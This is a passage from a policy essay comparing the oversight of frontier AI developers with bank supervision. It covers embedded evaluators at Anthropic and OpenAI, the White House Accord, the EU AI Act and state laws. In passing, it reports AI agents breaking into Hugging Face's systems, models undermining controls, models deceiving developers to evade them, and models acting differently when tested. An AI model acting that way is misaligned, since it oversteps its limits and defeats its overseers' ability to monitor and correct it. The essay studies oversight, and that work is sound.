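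The comparison is somewhat unfair to supervision. California was investigating a company it might sue, so OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to give it as little as possible. Bank examiners visit regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and Wills argues that companies cooperate when openness leads to lighter oversight. METR also got its access on OpenAI's terms, which excluded the decisions California wanted to investigate.

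A government could avoid most of this problem by leaving the testing with AISI and CAISI and giving a different body the right to inspect records. The testers and inspectors would have to share some information, and developers might start to treat the testers as informants. Even so, the risk to cooperation is a much better argument against making the institutes supervisors than against letting any public body see the records. Voluntary cooperation is also not guaranteed under the current arrangement, since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement.

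### People

Even if developers shared everything, the institutes might not have enough staff to analyze it. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and retain AI experts and to keep up with the industry. As an example of the work involved, METR's investigation used, in six days, about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. That amount, which doesn't include salaries, is 4% of CAISI's annual allocation.

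Three people could not read all the transcripts in that time, so they relied on AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR warns that these agents made errors and that it probably did not catch them all. An institute with unlimited access to five developers would have far more material, so it might overlook an important warning.

However, most of that work came from studying the agents' behaviour. Launch approvals, written objections and incident logs are much shorter. A small team with experience in auditing or accident investigation could read them and interview the people they name, with technical experts on call to explain what an alert meant. METR has also urged developers to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause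 investigations*. A reliable log would help a small team decide where to start.

Governments could also leave the work to others. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, while an article in Lawfare discusses an industry body under government supervision, modelled on the one that writes and enforces rules for American securities firms. Either approach would let companies pay for expertise that governments can't afford, but it would make the inspectors depend on the industry's money. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors would face that problem from the beginning because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

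## Arrangements and laws that reach further into the company

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting private evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators can read more of a company's internal material than AISI or CAISI is publicly known to have seen, but they don't work for a government. The European Union and California have laws that require developers to give officials some internal information, and New York has one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

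| Arrangement | Who sees internal risk assessments | Staff interviews | Who can refuse | Does a government receive the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Yes | Anthropic | Only what METR publishes |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Assessors see selected safety documents | Yes, with limits on publication | OpenAI | Only what they publish |
| White House Accord | Auditors and a board committee | Not among its terms | Any signatory | No |
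| EU AI Act | The European Commission, on request | No express power | Nobody, without risking a fine | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The state gets summaries | No | Nobody, without risking a fine | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state gets summaries | No | Nobody, without risking a fine | Yes, from 2027 |

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. He cited as a precedent the supervisors who work alongside bank employees (passage quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

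Anthropic started with METR, giving six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who have seen the material can publish their conclusions instead.

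By the time of the announcement, METR had been at work for two months. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

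METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. A tester who had only the latest model could not have estimated AI's share, because more staff or more computing power could also explain faster progress.

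METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

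In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official who had read only the public report would have had less reason to ask about the threshold.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories the two defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important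 evidence it could and could not discuss.

This is a reasonable way to keep secrets from rivals, but readers have to trust METR on much of the reasoning. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. A bank's supervising agency would receive the full findings and could ask a second team to check them, but Anthropic's arrangement with METR has no equivalent step.

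Gyges objects to the comparison with bank supervision. He argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke, and that it is too small and too closely connected to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties from an audit.

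He is right about authority, but METR's record on independence is better than his argument suggests. It published a finding that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold, which the company had little commercial reason to want made public. His point about size also has some merit, since two and a half people working on a single question for eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person.

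A permanent team at one company also can't easily compare it with others. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told an October conference that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, and that repeating one may require the model's weights. METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The exercise resembled a horizontal review of several banks, except that any of the four companies could have declined to take part.

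Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence. A law that guaranteed the evaluators' access would answer Gyges's most serious objection.

### OpenAI's narrower version

On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. The pilot the company announced two months later appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

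Each has a separate task. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

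Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and safety cases, a kind of internal risk assessment in which a developer argues that what it is doing is safe enough. Transluce has therefore been promised more than either government institute is known to have received.

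But OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part, and it decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, but it may not publish any results about internal-only models. Its public report could therefore omit a finding about a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. The committee can put pressure on executives that METR's readers cannot. The terms do not provide for giving the unredacted report to a government.

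Apollo Research can interview OpenAI employees, but it can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces these terms.

The rule prevents an assessor from printing one employee's mistake as a fact. It also weakens interviews where they are most useful, in finding out what nobody wrote down. If an engineer told Apollo that nobody checks the alerts at night, and Apollo had no staff rota or other proof, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. Managers might then work out who had made it. Employees who understood this would probably be more careful about what they said.

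Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Some of the assessors have interests of their own. Apollo Research has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if developers accept the case for embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help with the more common problem of assessors being tempted by job offers.

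Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good case that testing a finished model misses dangers inside the company. It adds that models may recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may be misleading. Records of what models did during ordinary work can help with that problem, but more pre-release testing of the same kind would not solve it.

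Apollo also warns in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. None of the OpenAI terms made public so far requires the company to delay a training run or a launch because of an assessor's finding.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Microsoft, which has agreements with both government institutes, did not sign. Trump published the document, which is two pages long including the signatures, on his social network.

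The Accord calls for four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
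- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

Large banks have similar layers of oversight, with government examiners above them. Under the Accord, the highest layer is the company's board. A company that followed the Accord fully would produce the kind of records an examiner would want, such as audit findings and reports to directors, but would not have to show them to AISI, CAISI or anyone else in government.

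The third layer also leaves much to the company's discretion, because the Accord sets no minimum for what the auditor must see or whom it may interview. If OpenAI's pilot meets the commitment, a company can meet it with an arrangement that lets it approve the assessor's staff and refuse further access.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). This approach has some practical advantages. Six competitors accepted the same outline in one day, whereas a bill could take years. The companies can also change their methods as the technology changes, and they agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

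*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) critically summarises the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord does not penalise a company that skips a layer, and competitors could not easily find out. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). It is unclear whether the companies would have to show this board their audit reports.

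### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving officials a bank examiner's right to documents. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to provide the documents the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to judge its compliance. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public safety. The Commission can therefore ask for risk assessments, and probably for records of who approved them if those records bear on compliance.

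If the documents are not enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access, which can include source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall a model.

A developer that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to the model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which is large enough that the decision to refuse would go to the board.

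The Commission has less power to get information from employees. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives it an express right to interview them, and a developer's lawyers may answer a request for information on behalf of the company, which remains responsible if the answer is false or incomplete. An official who reads a lawyer's letter is much less likely to learn of an overruled objection than one who can question the head of the safety team.

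The accompanying Code of Practice fills part of the gap by making some disclosure routine. It is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Under the safety chapter, a developer gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of its most capable models. In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and the developer may redact it only where national security law requires. European officials should therefore routinely receive a fuller justification than either AISI or CAISI is publicly known to get.

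A report written for a regulator is still different from an internal document. It may describe the final decision accurately but leave out the argument that came before it, although the Commission can request more under Article 91. The national security exception could also become more important if the US government classified its own test results, because an American developer might then have to remove them from the copy it sent to the Commission.

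Another weakness is that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market. Its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI's internal research model might have qualified for that exclusion until its agents broke into another company's computers. A developer can also launch outside the EU first, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

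Opponents of the Act say its demands discourage companies from releasing new products in Europe. That is a real drawback if officials ask for material they don't have the staff to read. Supporters reply that the most demanding rules apply to only a few companies, which already write most of these documents for their own use. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so a well-run developer's main burden should be answering questions. It is difficult to judge from the first four months how hard the Commission will press companies.

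### California and New York

The US government once planned to collect similar information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the largest models to report regularly on their training plans, security and safety test results. The proposal depended on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded before the department finalized the rule.

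California has since gone further than the federal government with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model.

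SB 53 also covers models that never reach the public. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and normally send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so developers have less reason to make them vague.

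SB 53 requires developers to report regularly to a government on internal risk, and nothing published about the AISI or CAISI agreements describes a similar duty. But the company writes the summary that the Office of Emergency Services receives. If a developer's risk team objected that nobody was watching for alerts at night, the company might report only that it monitors its models. SB 53 does not give the office a right to demand the full assessment or question the people who wrote it.

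Under California's law, staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents can report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and tell the employee who made the report each month what they have done about it. State officials can therefore hear from risk staff, as bank examiners can, but only if an employee decides to come forward.

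Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither. The break-in could still qualify under a separate provision for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but the company would have to accept that this had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

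Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's duties on developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, so the threat of bad publicity probably matters more. The attorney general can also issue subpoenas, though California says OpenAI handed over little in response to them before the November lawsuit.

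New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties will rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The state is placing the office that oversees the law in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office's staff will have colleagues who know how to read a company's internal documents, but the Act does not give them a bank examiner's right to enter a company and obtain those documents.

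Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, arguing that it mostly required what careful developers already did. Critics of the California and New York laws object that separate rules in each state would be costly to follow, and that national security is a federal matter. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. The cost objection is weaker while the two laws closely resemble each other, and a federal law could replace both. If the state laws were removed without a federal replacement, no American government would have a general right to a developer's internal risk summaries.

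### Compulsory access in Washington and London

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill to create a federal AI Safety Board, which would get access to new models 45 days before release. An objection stopped the bill, so the American institute still depends on voluntary agreements and on Executive Order 14409, which sets a voluntary maximum of 30 days.

The extra fifteen days would allow time for AISI's light, standard and elevated tests to be done one after another. Going by AISI's published tiers, these would take about 34 days. Allowing another eight days for set-up, checking and reporting brings the total to 42, which leaves three days of Warner's 45-day period for the developer to respond.

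Some updates now take only about a week to train, so a serious objection to a fixed 45-day wait for every update is that it would hold back small improvements, including safer versions of a model already on sale. A law could avoid these delays by requiring the full wait only for models that are substantially more capable. Early access alone would not show a board what the company had done with the model in the meantime, so it would complement a right to internal records but could not replace it.

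Since the July incidents in AISI's hacking tests, the British government has refused to rule out compulsory testing. The governing Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but AISI still has no legal right to test anything.

The July incidents showed that the models were dangerous enough to need testing, but they are a weak argument for legally requiring developers to share models, because AISI already had these ones and its own test set-up contributed to what happened. The incidents better support strict rules on containment. Anthropic's decision to launch Mythos 5.1 without AISI is stronger evidence for a legal duty, because voluntary cooperation failed in that case.

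A British law requiring testing would be hardest to use against the companies it was meant for, because most frontier developers are American and Parliament could realistically enforce the law only on those that do business in Britain. A developer could respond by delaying its British launch. If the White House again asked it to keep a model from AISI, the company would have to choose between a British penalty and angering the US government, which had recently forced a competitor's products offline.

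AISI might also lose some of the help it gets from developers' engineers if the law compelled access. Parliament could reduce that risk by requiring access only when a developer had refused it, and otherwise leaving the present arrangements alone. Such a law would give AISI access to the model, but Parliament would have to add a separate power for it to obtain the developer's risk assessments and interview its staff. The obvious template is the power that British financial regulators already hold over banks.
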